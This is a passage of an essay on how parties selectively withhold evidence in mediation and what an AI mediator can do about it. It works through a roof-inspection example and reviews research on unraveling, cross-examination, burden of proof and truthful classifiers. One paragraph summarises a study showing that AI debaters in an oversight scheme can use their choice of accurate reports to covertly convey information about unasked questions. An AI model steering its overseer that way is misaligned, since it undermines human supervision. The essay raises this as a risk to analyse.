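A limit on exhibits weakens the result. If each side may file only three reports, the mediator reads three passes and three fails. A mediator who takes these at face value reaches a posterior of 0.23 and a payment of $4,100. A careful mediator who knows there were ten inspections can infer only that between three and seven were passes, which gives a posterior of 0.28. Both posteriors are much closer to the full record's 0.02 than the 0.55 the careful mediator reached from the contractor's selection alone, but the contractor still gets more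 than ten times what the full record would justify.

### An owner without them

If the contractor alone has the reports, the owner can say that the roof leaks but can't produce any of the failing reports. A mediator that relies on the owner to fill gaps will receive three passing reports and no contrary evidence, and will propose $16,000.

The owner's silence might even make matters worse. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) shows that the more likely an opponent was to find any contrary evidence, the more its silence suggests to an arbitrator that there is none. The same reasoning applies to the roof. Suppose the form takes three reports and the contractor is equally likely to hold three or ten. An owner who has copies of the reports files any that record a fail.

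| Chance that the owner has copies | Posterior after three passes and a silent owner | Proposed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 | $11,300 |
| 50% | 0.69 | $12,400 |
| 90% | 0.83 | $14,900 |
| 100% | 0.91 | $16,300 |

The 90% row is the dangerous one for an owner without a copy. Because most owners in that row have copies, the mediator reasonably takes silence as a good sign, and the contractor who hides six fails from an owner without a copy collects $14,900. The mediator is right on average, but this owner would have been better off if nobody expected owners to have copies.

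Adding a second party does not restore unraveling either. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator sets compensation using verifiable submissions from a plaintiff and a defendant, but cannot verify how much each of them knows. The unraveling argument then fails, although the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple decision rule.

### Facts that neither side raises

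Both parties may want to hide the same fact. This could not happen if they cared only about dividing $18,000, since whatever one lost the other would gain, but real parties also have interests outside the dispute. Suppose the contractor and the owner both know that they skipped a required building permit to save time. Either could be fined if this came out, so neither mentions it. The mediator may then propose a settlement that leaves the permit problem for the next buyer of the house.

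Damaska compares adversary and judge-led trials in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, and writes that information may stay hidden because this serves one party or both, and that parties in an adversary system may agree not to submit certain facts. In the judge-led systems Damaska describes, the parties cannot make such agreements, and the court must look into every relevant fact within the limits of the charge.

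Competition can even reduce disclosure. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies each sell a drug that works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either let consumers learn whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing.

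| Company 1 | Company 2 | Share of consumers who buy from 1 | Share who buy from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Reveals | Reveals nothing | 20% | 40% |
| Reveals | Reveals | 34% | 34% |

Both drug companies would sell more if both disclosed their test results. But each sells more by withholding its own results, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, because each would want to publish the results for the other's drug.

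The general result is that competition is guaranteed to give the reader no less information than collusion only when each party can supply alone whatever the parties could supply together. Suppose two competing parties revealed less than they would have chosen to reveal jointly. At least one of them must prefer the joint choice, and if it can supply the missing information alone, it will. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the parties choose what to investigate and everyone sees the results, so the model doesn't cover hiding old reports, but it still shows why access matters. If an owner keeps the contractor's surveyor off the roof, and only the contractor has photographs of the timbers under the tiles, neither can supply what the other leaves out.

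Even parties that could reveal everything may prefer that both stay silent. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties take turns, each may hold back a fact that helps its own case because revealing it would provoke the other into revealing something more damaging. The owner might not mention a missed deadline if the contractor could answer with emails in which the owner kept changing the design.

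Private sessions can also keep the opposing party from supplying what is missing. Mediators often meet each party alone, and an AI mediator can easily do the same in separate chats. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that everyone observes the information each party provides, which isn't true in a private session. If the contractor shows its three passing reports only to the mediator, the owner doesn't learn that they need an answer. The owner may hold all six failing reports but never think to send them, believing that the argument is about delay. A contractor who saves the passes for a final written reply has the same advantage if the owner gets no further turn.

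Private sessions are worth keeping because a contractor may admit to a mediator what it would never admit to the owner. The mediator could still ask each side for permission to pass on any evidence that affects its proposal. It could tell the owner, "The contractor relies on three passed inspections. Do you have any other reports?" Evidence that a party won't allow the other side to see deserves less weight, because that side has had no chance to answer it.

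A party can also use its answer to one question to influence another. In AI debate, a proposed way to supervise powerful AI systems, two such systems argue before a judge with far less computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, a debater still has some choice over what it reports, and can use that choice to convey information about a second question that nobody asked the judge to decide. Suppose a procedure guaranteed the right answer on whether a roof is sound. A contractor with several equally good reports to choose from could still submit the one that mentions the owner's blocked gutters, hoping to influence a later argument about water damage.

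### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

A mediator that can't trust the parties to complete the record might prefer to investigate for itself. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who decides from a personal investigation. The adversarial procedure is strictly better in the model, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when evidence is missing. A well-chosen burden makes a party's silence informative. In the roof case, it would make sense to place the burden on the contractor, who is more likely to hold inspection reports.

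An earlier version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) traces the advantage of the adversarial procedure to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. But as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the model, the two advocates draw two independent signals and the neutral investigator draws only one. The model therefore doesn't show that advocates would do better than an investigator who had seen both signals.

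Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial court always does better. Their adversarial court uses only the most favorable evidence from each side, and their inquisitorial court takes the average of a neutral sample.

For example, suppose the contractor and the owner can choose from the same ten surveyors' estimates of the roof's remaining life, which have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two years. The contractor submits the highest estimate and the owner the lowest. The two exaggerations cancel on average, so a mediator can take the midpoint without knowing how many estimates there were. The midpoint has a standard deviation of about 0.86 years, compared with 0.63 for the average of all ten. If the errors were instead spread evenly over a fixed range, with the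 same standard deviation of two years, the midpoint would be more accurate than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.43 years.

The errors cancel only if the parties have roughly equal resources. If the contractor picks the best of ten estimates and the owner can afford only one, the midpoint is on average 1.5 years too long. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that an adversarial system achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can investigate, which can produce large inequalities. A system in which the state controls the spending may therefore still be better.

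An owner without copies of the contractor's reports could commission new inspections at $300 each. Getting three fails takes five inspections on average ($1,500) if the roof is defective and fifteen ($4,500) if it is sound. Three fails would lower the proposal of a mediator that takes reports at face value from $16,000 to $4,100, so even the owner of a sound roof would profit from paying for fifteen inspections and hiding the twelve passes. An owner with a leaking roof who cannot afford inspections could not answer the contractor.

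Independent investigation would have drawbacks for the mediator too. Damaska observes that a judge who leads the questioning must first study the file, forms a theory of the case early, and may then be more receptive to evidence that fits it. A judge who listens to two advocates can suspend judgment for longer.

### How partisan investigators search

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested whether partisans find more facts. The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a tavern stabbing, where the only issue was whether the defendant had acted in justified self-defense. In five rounds, the students could buy facts from the experimenter at a price that rose with each purchase. They then chose which facts to give the judge.

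Half the students worked for a client and would earn more if that client won. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also varied what each student believed about the opposing attorney's role, and the share of facts for sale that favored the student's side (25%, 50% or 75%).

When only 25% of the facts favored their client, partisans bought an average of 24.5 or 27.5 facts, depending on the opponent's role, compared with 19.0 or 21.5 for neutral attorneys. There was no significant difference when the facts were balanced or favorable. As expected, partisans passed along almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral attorneys passed along nearly the same mix of facts as they had found.

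The judge did not get more facts when the attorneys competed. Pairs of attorneys presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between two partisans, two neutral attorneys and one of each. However, the mix of facts did change with the type of pair. The first number in each pair of numbers in the table is the percentage of facts favoring one side. When only one attorney is partisan, that is the partisan's side.

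| Facts the attorneys found | Presented by two neutral attorneys | Presented by one partisan and one neutral attorney | Presented by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

The purchases almost fully explain the last figure. Partisans facing each other bought 27.5 facts when a quarter were favorable and 17.0 when three quarters were. If each passes on only the favorable ones, the judge gets about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, a 35–65 split. The side with the better case stopped looking early, which gave the other side a chance to narrow the gap.

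Lind and colleagues see some value in this, because the facts attorneys happen to find first may not represent the whole case. When those facts do represent it, the stronger party loses some of its advantage. A 36–64 split would make a weak case look considerably better than it is to a mediator that counts the facts on each side.

The experiment was small, with eight to ten pairs in most comparisons, and the researchers paired the students only after they had worked separately. It also charged for every fact, while the argument for relying on opponents is strongest when both sides already have the evidence. Real disputes over small sums are probably closer to the experiment than to the theory in this respect, because searching takes time and a party who is comfortably ahead has little reason to keep looking.

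### Questioning a party about withheld evidence

An owner who can't produce the failing reports can still ask the contractor about them. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi examine whether it works that well when used to show that the other side withheld something.

In their model, a plaintiff must prove a claim to an arbitrator. The evidence is either one imperfect document or that document plus a second, conclusive one. Each side spends money searching and may find all the evidence or none. A plaintiff who finds a favorable first document and an unfavorable second one files only the first. A defendant who has also found the evidence produces the second document and wins. If the defendant has found nothing, the defendant's lawyer cross-examines the plaintiff,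 looking for signs of a second document.

The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail this questioning, whether or not the plaintiff is honest. The lawyer's best strategy is to make the questions as hard as possible while ensuring that a failure still persuades the arbitrator to reject the claim. Some honest plaintiffs then fail along with those who conceal facts. Like the judge in the prosecutor's example, the arbitrator follows the result but gains nothing from it, because for a given search effort, cross-examination replaces some wrongful wins for plaintiffs with an equal number of wrongful wins for defendants.

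Both sides then search less for evidence. The defendant relies on questioning instead of looking for documents, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that questioning might discredit. Decisions become less accurate than they would be without questioning.

The main safeguard is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions after cross-examination so that a witness who seemed evasive can explain. Some plaintiffs who are concealing facts also manage to explain away suspicion, but in the model honest plaintiffs benefit more. Questioning by the arbitrator has the same effect if the arbitrator can ask the same questions.

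In a numerical example from Fluet and Lanzi, an arbitrator who saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. In the second kind of questioning, answers more often suggest concealment, even when the plaintiff is honest.

| Procedure | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
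| First kind, cross-examination only | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| First kind, with redirect | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Second kind, cross-examination only | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Second kind, with redirect | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Redirect helps in both cases, but questioning beats no questioning only in the first, and by less than one percentage point. These results come from chosen parameters, not measurements of real hearings. But cross-examination alone ranks below no questioning throughout the model, including in a version where the defendant's lawyer refuses to cross-examine a plaintiff known to be honest.

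An AI mediator is well placed to provide the safeguard. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for sexual assault hearings at American colleges, under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful. The owner could likewise send questions to the mediator, which would drop "Isn't it true that you are hiding something?" and keep "How many inspections did you commission, and who carried them out?" The contractor would answer in writing, and the mediator could follow up on anything unclear before drawing a conclusion. An honest contractor who had forgotten one inspector's name would have time to look it up.

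Careful questioning still discourages some searching for evidence. In the example, plaintiffs find the evidence 86% of the time without questioning and 83% or 84% of the time with cross-examination and redirect. Fluet and Lanzi compare this with compulsory disclosure, which can also reduce a party's incentive to gather evidence. A contractor who expects to account for every inspection may commission fewer.

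## The view that the procedure has to change

If an honest contractor and one hiding six failing results submit the same text, and the owner has nothing to add, a mediator cannot tell them apart by reading the file. The mediator can instead change what goes into the file by asking for particular documents, checking a claim itself, or announcing in advance how it will treat gaps.

Ordinary rules on exchanging documents don't achieve this by default. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), which parties can adopt in whole or in part, require each party to submit the documents on which it relies. The contractor relies on three passing reports, so it could comply by submitting only those. The other seven reports would be disclosed only if someone used a later provision.

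### Asking for named documents

The owner could send the contractor a request for "all inspection reports on this roof since 1 March". For electronic files, the owner can name search terms or the people whose files the contractor should search. The contractor must hand over the documents or give reasons for objecting, and the arbitrators can rule on the objection.

Arbitrators can also act without a request. At any time before the case ends, they can ask a party for documents or seek them from an outsider, such as an inspector. They can appoint their own expert to examine the roof. These powers matter most when the owner doesn't know about the other inspections and so cannot request the reports.

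The International Bar Association's rules also help a little when a party steers the outcome by choosing what to investigate. An expert hired by a party must describe the instructions the party gave. If the contractor told a surveyor to run a one-hour water test, the surveyor would have to say so, and the mediator could ask why the test did not last 24 hours. But the surveyor would not have to mention any surveyors who tested the roof earlier, and might not know about them.

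### Turning an omission into a false statement

Under the same rules, a witness must affirm that a written statement is true, but not that it is complete. The contractor could therefore honestly affirm that the roof passed three inspections without mentioning the others. A certificate of completeness would prevent this by asking how many inspections the roof has had and who carried them out, and by requiring the contractor to sign a declaration that the list is complete. A contractor with ten reports would then have to disclose all ten inspections or lie.

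Nobody can verify that such a list is complete, but one call to an unlisted inspector is enough to prove that a report is missing. A contractor who has certified the list as complete also can't claim to have thought three reports were sufficient.

Certificates also help honest contractors. Suppose again that a contractor is equally likely to have three reports or ten, and that those with ten file only three passes whenever this raises their payment. Without the certificate, three passes gave a posterior of 0.43 and a payment of $7,700. If nine in ten of the contractors who would gain by lying on the certificate tell the truth, three passes and a stated total of three give a posterior of 0.79, and the honest contractor with three reports gets about $14,200.

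A contractor asked about "inspections" might leave out a "condition survey" that found the same leaks and still claim to have answered truthfully. A broader question, such as "Has anyone examined this roof for defects?", is harder to evade.

### Duties when only one side is heard

English courts impose a much broader duty on a party who appears alone. A claimant who fears that a warning might prompt an opponent to hide money can ask for a freezing order without telling the opponent. In return, the claimant owes the court full and frank disclosure. As Mondaq's *Without Notice Applications* explains, the claimant must volunteer every fact that might reasonably matter, including facts that hurt the claimant's case and facts that a proper inquiry would have uncovered.

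The judge in Fundo Soberano v dos Santos explained that this duty exists because a court that hears only one party has to be able to rely on that party's account. According to Latham & Watkins' *English High Court Confirms the Strict Duty of Full and Frank Disclosure* (2018), he found eight material breaches, cancelled the freezing order and refused to grant a new one. The law firm Kingsley Napley says that cancelling the order is the general rule, and that the rule is deliberately extreme so that it deters breaches. Its *2025 in Review* (2025) covers two more cases in which High Court judges cancelled the order.

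A claimant can lose an order this way even with a respectable case. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Court of Appeal in UK upholds decision to set aside worldwide freezing order*, the claimant in Mex Group v Ford had not properly disclosed adverse findings against it in another court or explained why it had waited more than a year to apply. In the judgment on the National Archives site, the appeal court accepted that the claimant had a good arguable case, partly because of documents that emerged later. The first judge had other reasons for cancelling the order, including that the respondents had no assets in England.

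An owner who has never heard of the failing reports is in much the same position as someone who doesn't know about a hearing. Both sides may be present in the mediation, but only the contractor can speak about the reports. That is a good argument for a duty to volunteer harmful facts even when the other side takes part. English family law already imposes such a duty in claims over money and property after a divorce, where each party owes full and frank disclosure to the other party and to the court, according to ICLR's *Duty of material disclosure and without notice applications*.

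The penalty is harder to apply in mediation. Someone whose assets a court has frozen soon finds out and has a strong reason to look for omissions in the application, whereas an owner who has settled usually stops looking. Suppose a settlement required the contractor to return the whole $16,000 if its list of inspections proved incomplete. The full record was worth only $390, so the contractor would still gain on average by lying unless the chance of discovery was at least 98%. The settlement would need a further penalty, or the mediator would need to check some of the facts before anyone signed.

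### Checking one fact out of several

A mediator with a small budget may be able to check only one thing. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check only one. For example, an employer might have time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous bosses. The listener can't punish lies, so every speaker claims that the request is justified.

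Suppose the roof has a front slope and a back slope. The quality of each is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely and the two slopes independent. The contractor deserves payment if the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the mediator can send a surveyor to one slope.

| Who chooses the slope | Quality needed for payment | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator | 1/2 | 1/4 |
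| The contractor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The contractor | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Letting the contractor choose doesn't reduce the number of errors if the pass mark stays at 1/2, because contractors with one good slope and one terrible slope show the good one. With a pass mark of 2/3, three kinds of error remain:

- Both slopes fall short of 2/3, but together they reach 1.
- The front slope reaches 2/3, but the back is too poor for the total to reach 1.
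- The back slope reaches 2/3, but the front is too poor.

On a graph of all possible pairs of qualities, the errors form three right-angled triangles, each with two sides of length 1/3. Each triangle has an area of 1/18, so the total chance of error is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better in this example. The contractor's choice of evidence is useful to the mediator as long as the mediator applies a higher standard to evidence the contractor has picked.

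Checking at random can also help. Suppose a job has three parts, each equally likely to be sound or defective, and the contractor deserves payment if at least two are sound. The contractor names two parts as sound, and the mediator tosses a coin to choose which one to check. A deserving contractor always passes. A contractor with only one sound part names it and a defective one, and passes half the time. Such contractors make up 3/8 of the total, so the mediator is wrong 3/16 of the time, or about 19%. The best rule without a coin toss is wrong 25% of the time.

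Some error is unavoidable with only one check. Suppose a two-part job deserves payment only if both parts are sound, and a contractor tells the mediator that they are. Refusing payment would be unfair to an honest contractor. Checking only one part would let through a contractor whose other part is defective. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, under any rule, the chances of error for the honest contractor and the two contractors with one defective part add up to at least 1.

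The mediator could check inspection results in the same way. Suppose the contractor lists all ten inspectors and says that eight passed the roof, when only four did. If the mediator phones one of those eight at random, it has a 50% chance of discovering the lie. Three calls raise the chance to 93%. But if the contractor lists only three inspectors, all of whom passed the roof, calling them would not reveal the omission. The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model knows from the start which facts exist, whereas the mediator would first need a complete list of inspectors from the contractor or someone else.

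### Announcing how to treat silence

In the water-test example, the mediator gained by announcing in advance that it would accept only the 24-hour test. The contractor had not yet chosen a test, so the announcement could change which evidence came into existence. Once the evidence exists, an announcement meant to give parties a reason to hand it over may not help. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove in *Evidence Games* that, under certain conditions, a reader who fixes its response in advance does no better than one who draws the right conclusion after seeing what was disclosed.

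The 2015 version of *Evidence Games* gives the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The professor wants as much as possible, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth.

| What the professor has | Share of professors | Worth | Pay if the dean decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| No evidence | 50% | 60 | 50 |
| Bad evidence | 25% | 30 | 50 |

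Professors with bad evidence stay silent, as do those with no evidence, and the average worth of the combined group is 50. To get the bad evidence disclosed, the dean would have to promise at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more would move both salaries further from what the professors are worth. If the dean paid 30 for bad evidence and slightly less for silence, everyone with bad evidence would disclose it, but professors with no evidence would get about half of what they are worth. The average squared error would triple, from 150 to about 450.

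The result requires every party to want the highest possible payment, whatever evidence it holds. Each party must be able to reveal all or only some of its evidence, and must slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when doing so makes no difference to the payment. The reader must want to get as close as possible to the right figure. Hart and colleagues show that commitment can help if one of these conditions fails. For instance, a professor with bad evidence might want a salary near 50 because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. A dean who promised 75 for silence and 30 for bad evidence could get the professor to reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is.

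The contractor in the roof case simply wants more money, so the main result applies, and it counts against a mediator promising not to hold silence against anyone. Hart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the American right to silence, and argue that courts should let juries draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. The model assumes that parties already know how the reader will respond to silence. First-time users may not know this, so an announcement can still help them.

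### Legal advice and the burden of proof

*Lawyer Advising in Evidence Disclosure* (Che and Severinov, 2007) models a dispute in which legal advice changes what the parties file but not who wins, as long as lawyers disclose everything that helps their clients. Two parties may each hold the same piece of evidence, and a judge must rule for one of them. The parties don't know how the judge will read the law, but a lawyer does, and so knows which documents will hurt.

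Suppose a contractor without a lawyer files a photograph that a lawyer would have said to withhold, and it turns out to hurt the case. In the model, this mistake happens only when the judge reads the law so unfavorably that the contractor would have lost without the photograph too. The opposite mistake, withholding a photograph that would have helped, happens only when the contractor would have won anyway.

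This is somewhat reassuring about tools such as the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, which can give a party a lawyer's sense of how the decision-maker will see the case. But the model includes only one piece of evidence, which a party either files or withholds, whereas a contractor choosing among ten reports has more ways to use the simulator.

Legal advice does matter if a lawyer can credibly withhold evidence that would have helped the client. A lawyer with a reputation for presenting very little makes a client's silence look less suspicious, so the judge is more likely to blame the other side for the missing evidence. This benefits the client but makes the ruling less accurate. The parties can't both gain from hiring such lawyers, though each may feel it has to hire one.

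Che and Severinov propose assigning the burden of proof to one party in advance. When neither side files anything, their judge weighs the suspicion that the first party is hiding something against the same suspicion about the second. Reducing both suspicions in the right proportion leaves the ruling unchanged, so the judge can keep reducing them until one reaches zero. Only one party then has to worry about how its silence looks, and lawyers have less room to influence the judge. This fits Hart and colleagues' result, because the gain comes from preventing lawyers from withholding helpful evidence, and a party that leans towards the truth would not withhold it.

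### Decision rules that never reward withholding

Computer scientists have built the same idea into classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject". *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) begins with American college admissions. Some applicants take both of the main tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test.

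Suppose the college would like to accept applicants who report only a high ACT score, but reject those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. An applicant with both scores would then hide the SAT result. The college must therefore accept both kinds of applicant or reject both. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier f truthful if, for any record x and any record x′ that an applicant can make by deleting items from x,

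f(x) ≥ f(x′)

Withholding then never helps. A mediator that takes reports at face value breaks this condition, because it gives the contractor 0.89 for three passes and 0.02 for all ten reports. The problem is difficult only because some honest applicants have gaps. If every applicant had every item, the college could reject incomplete records.

The paper presents three ways to train a truthful classifier:

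- **MINCUT** starts from the number of good and bad applicants with each possible record. It chooses which records to accept so as to make the fewest mistakes, and never accepts a record while rejecting a fuller version of it. This is the best possible rule if the counts are exact, but with many features it learns accidents of the training data.
- **Hill-Climbing** combines several simple classifiers, each of which needs a particular set of items and rejects anyone who lacks one. An applicant who satisfies any of them gets in. The procedure retrains each classifier in turn on the applicants that the others reject.
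- **IC-LR** modifies logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted scores. Every item has a value and a weight of zero or more, and a missing item counts as zero, so adding an item can't lower the total.

For the roof, IC-LR's approach would look like a form with ten slots, where each pass adds a point and a fail or an empty slot adds nothing. The contractor would file all four passes and lose nothing by adding the six fails.

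Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of credit applications. They deleted 20% of the values at random to imitate honest gaps, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. The researchers sorted numerical values into ranges, and both methods used all the features.

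| Data | Ordinary method, full reporting | Ordinary method, strategic withholding | IC-LR, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

IC-LR loses between 0.4 and 3 percentage points when everyone reports in full, and gains 8 to 27 points when applicants withhold. That is worthwhile if withholding is common. But the simulated applicants knew the classifier well enough to find the best items to hide, and real applicants would probably find fewer opportunities. The researchers also trained the classifiers on truthful records, which a mediation platform may not have if parties in past disputes hid documents too.

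The best method depends on the data. MINCUT did little better than guessing with all the features, but reached 63% to 79% accuracy with four features sorted into ranges. The ordinary method occasionally performed well. In the Australian and Polish data, with four features not sorted into ranges, it matched Hill-Climbing under strategic withholding because the values it filled in happened to count against the applicant.

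Later work examines when such rules are practical to compute. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, give an efficient algorithm for finding the best truthful rule when all parties want the same outcome, as contractors seeking payment do, and prove that the problem becomes computationally hard when preferences differ even slightly. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) addresses the opposite concern, that people who keep optional personal data private also deserve protection. This could matter in a dispute where a missing document contains medical or family details.

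### What a mediator cannot demand

Most mediators have no power to order a party to produce evidence. Arbitrators under the International Bar Association's rules often get that power from the parties' agreement, so a mediation platform could write similar duties to produce evidence into its terms. It could also decline to suggest a figure until both sides had answered its questions. But a contractor with a lot to hide could refuse to mediate on those terms, and the owner might then have to choose between an expensive lawsuit and a mediation without those duties.

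Confidentiality blocks some requests. The International Bar Association's rules let arbitrators exclude legally privileged documents and commercial secrets. They also protect statements made for settlement talks, but the inspection reports existed before the mediation, so that protection probably would not cover them. A contractor might therefore withhold them, fearing that the owner would use them in court if the talks failed. The parties could agree to use documents only in the mediation, as the rules already require for arbitration. In exceptional cases, arbitrators can have an independent expert read a disputed document and report only on whether the objection to producing it is valid. An AI system separate from the mediator could perhaps do this cheaply.

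A question also helps only if someone thinks to ask it. Che and Severinov cite an argument by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a party who answers carefully can leave its opponent knowing much less than it does, because nobody can ask every question. A platform that handles many roof disputes can learn to ask about inspections, permits and earlier leaks, but it is less likely to ask whether the roofer's apprentice sent the contractor a worried text message.

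These procedures can also hurt honest parties who have little data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues concede that their methods may disadvantage people with more missing data, much as immigrants without a credit history can struggle to get a credit card. They see this as partly unavoidable, because if someone could be accepted without providing any information, everyone could be accepted by withholding all of theirs. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds a similar pattern in a model of voluntary disclosure. Compared with full disclosure, parties with little data lose because the reader is suspicious of them, while parties with large datasets can gain by dropping unfavorable observations. Under the ten-slot scoring rule, the honest contractor who passed all three inspections would get the same score as one who passed three and failed seven.

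Checking claims individually is fairer to such a contractor, but checks make mistakes too. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study audits of faked information, which is what a false certificate of completeness would be. In their model, whether a party cheats depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so a 10% chance of losing $90,000 deters as well as a 50% chance of losing $18,000. But the larger penalty does more harm to an honest contractor whom an audit wrongly flags. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of auditing is just enough to deter cheating, and that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more checks.

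## Do people correct for missing evidence?

A mediator can make up for an omission through sceptical inference only if it knows what evidence the contractor has, and by relying on the opponent only if the owner has that evidence too. These conditions are met in some cases and not others, since only some building offices log inspections and only some inspectors send the owner a copy. A mediator that knows evidence is missing must also draw the right conclusion from its absence. In studies of how well people do this, people tend to correct in the right direction but not far enough.

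### Reading one side of a case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal disputes. Every student read a background paragraph. Some also read both sides' arguments, some read only one side's, and some read neither. All of them predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides voted for the plaintiff. They also gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true number.

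The researchers made it easy to correct for the missing side. Before each case, they reminded the students with partial information that the voters had seen more. They assigned the sides at random, so students had no reason to think the side they read was better. The arguments added no facts to the background and contained no surprises, so students could have guessed most of the other side's arguments.

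| Arguments the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| Neither side's | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Students who read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side and were more confident than those who read both, although they knew less. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments made less accurate predictions than those who read both. Those who read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as those who read both, but this looks like luck. The reported errors imply that the plaintiff got about 9.6 votes on average, and the other groups all predicted more, so a bias towards the defendant helped.

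The bias was largest in evenly balanced cases and small when nearly all the voters agreed. It was also larger when students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers, who spoke for nearly four minutes each. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9.

In a final experiment, every student read one side, but half first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question reduced the gap between readers of opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from not thinking about the other side rather than from a low opinion of its case.

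The same question would help a mediator less in the roof case, where the missing material is six failed inspections rather than arguments a reader could think up. A mediator that considered how strong the owner's case might be would probably have less confidence in its 0.89, but it could not work out the results of the missing reports this way.

### What readers make of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument directly. In each round of their game, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers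 would take silence to mean 1.

In the main experiment, 324 people played 45 rounds each. One group kept the same roles throughout and never learned the numbers that senders withheld. A second group also got no feedback but switched roles at random, which made little difference. A third group switched roles and saw the true number after every round.

| Secret number | Senders who reported it, without feedback (fixed roles) | Senders who reported it, with feedback |
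|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 95% |

Unraveling was therefore only partial. In the group with fixed roles, the numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.73, and receivers guessed 2.24 after silence. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so receivers moved about 60% of the way from that naive guess to the correct guess of 1.73. The remaining error was large enough that a sender with a 2 did better on average by hiding it.

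Jin and colleagues asked the players what they believed about each other. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. Many of the players who switched roles withheld low numbers strategically as senders but were still too trusting as receivers.

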